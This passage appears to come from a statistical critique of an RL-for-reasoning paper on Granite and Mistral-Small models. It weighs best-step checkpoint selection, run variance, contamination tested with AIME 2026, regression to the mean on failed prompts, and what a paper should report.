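We can also roughly estimate how much scores vary between training runs. Two RL runs started from each mid-trained checkpoint, one with science in the RL data and one without. Their final scores differed by 0.05 to 1.1 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.1 to 2.4 points on AIME 2025. This corresponds to a standard deviation per run of about 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 0.8 on AIME 2025, no more than sampling noise alone would produce. Variance between training runs therefore seems small here, and repeating RL from this Granite checkpoint would probably raise its AIME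 scores again. These estimates may be somewhat low because the paired runs share many prompts and may share a seed.

These runs are less helpful for ranking the RL data mixes. Granite's average score was 1.6 points lower with science in the RL data, but one run per mix isn't enough to show that science data hurts.

### The best step and the late slope

Each score in the table is from the "best-step checkpoint". Runwal and colleagues don't state how many checkpoints they compared or how they chose the best one. Their analysis of the weights covers steps 20 to 960, so a reasonable guess is that they evaluated the model every 20 steps, or about 50 times in all. If they picked the step with the highest AIME 2024 score, luck could account for up to 1.8 points of the 3.4-point gain.

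They probably didn't. For a sister run with science in the RL data, the project page gives higher scores than the paper on five of the six tests and the same score on GPQA. On AIME 2025, for example, the page gives 32.0% and the paper 29.6%. The page's scores average 1.5 points higher across the six tests. The page seems to use the best training step for each test, and the paper a single step for all of them.

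If the paper chose the step with the best overall average, the allowance for AIME 2024 shrinks to about 0.3 points. The allowance for GPQA is about 3 to 4 points. GPQA makes up a third of the average and has only three answers per question, so luck on GPQA largely determines which step has the best average. Neither allowance is large enough to overturn a result.

The claim that the curves had not levelled off is harder to assess. Runwal and colleagues describe "stable, monotonic improvements" in their ICML abstract but oscillation in the full paper. One would expect oscillation on the code tests. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with 279 programming problems and three answers to each, which would give every checkpoint a sampling error of about 1 point. Neighbouring checkpoints will often differ by a point or more even when the model's ability has not changed.

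Other results in the paper suggest that the late gains are small. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first 200 to 400 steps, and test scores also rose fastest early. But the learning rate fell steadily throughout, which may have flattened the curves. The paper doesn't report the slope of the curves late in training with a margin of error, or make a forecast that a longer run could test.

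Training scores can't supply the missing evidence. Granite-4 Micro, the smallest dense model, went from answering about 45% of science training questions correctly to 78% over 2,000 steps. But its largest reported GPQA gain from the RL mix with equal numbers of prompts per subject was 6 points.

### A contest held after training

The best evidence in the paper's favour is the models' improvement on AIME 2026. During RL, Granite's score rose from about 33% to 37%, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small's from about 30% to 38%. The MAA published the questions after all the training runs had finished, so they can't have been included in any stage of training or influenced the choice of recipe.

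The gains are also as large as expected from the older tests. RL raised Granite's odds of a correct answer by about 15% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The same increase in odds from a starting score of 33% would give 36%. For Mistral-Small, the improvement on AIME 2024 would give a score between 36% and 37%. Neither model shows the collapse on newer questions that made LIMR's gain doubtful. Contamination may have raised some of the older scores, but it poorly explains the gains from RL.

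Thirty questions is still a small sample. Across all three contests, Granite's average gain is about 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points for new questions, so it is not statistically significant. Mistral-Small's average gain is 6.6 points. Its scores may come from the best training step for each test, but after subtracting 1.8 points to allow for that, the gain is still 2.3 standard errors above zero. The claim that RL improved performance on new contest mathematics is therefore well supported for Mistral-Small and likely true for Granite.

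### Problems that Granite failed at the start

The direct evidence for new ability comes from another Granite run, with 19,000 RL prompts in each of the three subjects. Runwal and colleagues reached that number in code by adding random prompts that the mid-trained checkpoint had failed in all 16 attempts. They tracked the pass rate on these prompts and on mathematics prompts that the checkpoint had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Both rates rose steadily during training.

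A model can fail a problem sixteen times and still be able to solve it. With a true success rate of 17%, it would fail all sixteen attempts about 5% of the time, and with a rate of 1%, it would do so 85% of the time. A set of prompts chosen because the model failed them will therefore include some on which it was just unlucky. If the same checkpoint tried again, its average on these prompts would rise above zero without any training. This is regression to the mean, which affects any group that researchers select for an extreme score.

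The size of this effect can be estimated from the paper's own counts. Imagine a 17th attempt at every code prompt. If a prompt has exactly one success in 17 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall on any of them, so in one case out of 17 it falls on the last. The expected pass rate on the new attempt, among prompts that failed the first 16, is

$$\text{expected pass rate} = \frac{N_1}{17\,N_0}$$

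Here $N_0$ is the number of prompts with no success in the first 16 attempts, and $N_1$ is the number with exactly one success in 17 attempts. Only about 7,000 code prompts had any success in 16 attempts. If Runwal and colleagues screened all 142,000 prompts in their collection, $N_0$ is about 135,000 and $N_1$ can't be much above 7,000. The expected rate is then at most about 0.3%.

Regression to the mean would also appear entirely at the first new measurement, and the curve would then stay flat. It can't produce a climb that continues over hundreds of steps, so the climb must come from changes in the model.

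Memorised answers are only a minor worry here, even though these prompts belong to the training mix. At 64 prompts per step, one pass through 57,000 prompts takes about 890 steps, so a 1,000-step run would use most of them only once. If the curve shows the pass rate in each training batch, it is close to a held-out score on problems of the same kind.

What the climb can't show is whether the model gained new abilities. An average pass rate of 5% could mean that the model always solves one prompt in 20, or that it solves every prompt one time in 20. It could have become more reliable on problems it previously solved once in 500 tries. Some of the original failures may also have been failures to finish. In one printed example, the mid-trained model used up its 8,000-token limit on a geometry problem, and the RL-trained model solved the problem in 7,864 tokens. (The mid-trained model's program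 was also wrong, so finishing wasn't its only difficulty.)

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, which *PRISM* cites, treats it as unclear whether RL extends a model's abilities beyond those from pretraining. It uses synthetic tasks because researchers can't easily tell what a model learned from a huge and largely unknown collection of text. Researchers have the same difficulty telling what Granite learned from its pretraining text.

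### Sorting the claims

The still-rising curves are not evidence of new ability, because they plot average accuracy, which would also keep rising if the model were only becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve. The improvement on failed prompts is better evidence, but it needs to be compared with the mid-trained checkpoint's results when given many more attempts.

| Claim | Verdict | Cheapest missing measurement |
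|---|---|---|
| Granite's AIME scores rose on these questions | Supported | The score of every checkpoint, to size the best-step allowance |
| RL from this checkpoint would raise them again | Supported, by related runs | Two repeats with new seeds |
| The mathematics gain applies to new contests | Supported for Mistral-Small, unsettled for Granite | Per-question results on the three AIMEs |
| RL improved Granite's scientific reasoning | Unsettled | A count of unfinished and unreadable GPQA answers |
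| More RL would bring further gains | Unsettled | The late slope and its error, from existing scores |
| RL widened what Granite can solve | Unsupported so far | 256 new attempts by the mid-trained checkpoint on a sample of failed prompts |

Most of these need no further training. The last would require generating 76,800 answers for a sample of 300 prompts, the same number that RL generates in 75 steps. The 64 answers saved for each AIME question are enough for a first check that takes even less compute, comparing pass@64 before and after RL.

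### What a paper should report

With the following information, a reader could repeat this judgement on another paper without having to guess.

| What to report | What it lets a reader check | In *PRISM*? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per test and answers per question | Sampling error | Answers for mathematics and code, not GPQA |
| Per-question results before and after RL | Error for new questions | No |
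| Test settings, with counts of unfinished and unreadable answers | Whether the baseline had a handicap | Settings only |
| The final score of every training run | Whether the recipe works again | One run per configuration |
| Every checkpoint's score and the rule for choosing one | Luck in the best step | Curves, but no clear rule |
| The late slope with its error, and the learning-rate schedule | Whether the curve was still rising | Schedule only |
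| A test newer than all the training data | Contamination and overfitting | Yes, AIME 2026 |
| Pass@k before and after RL, with questions gained and lost | New ability | No |
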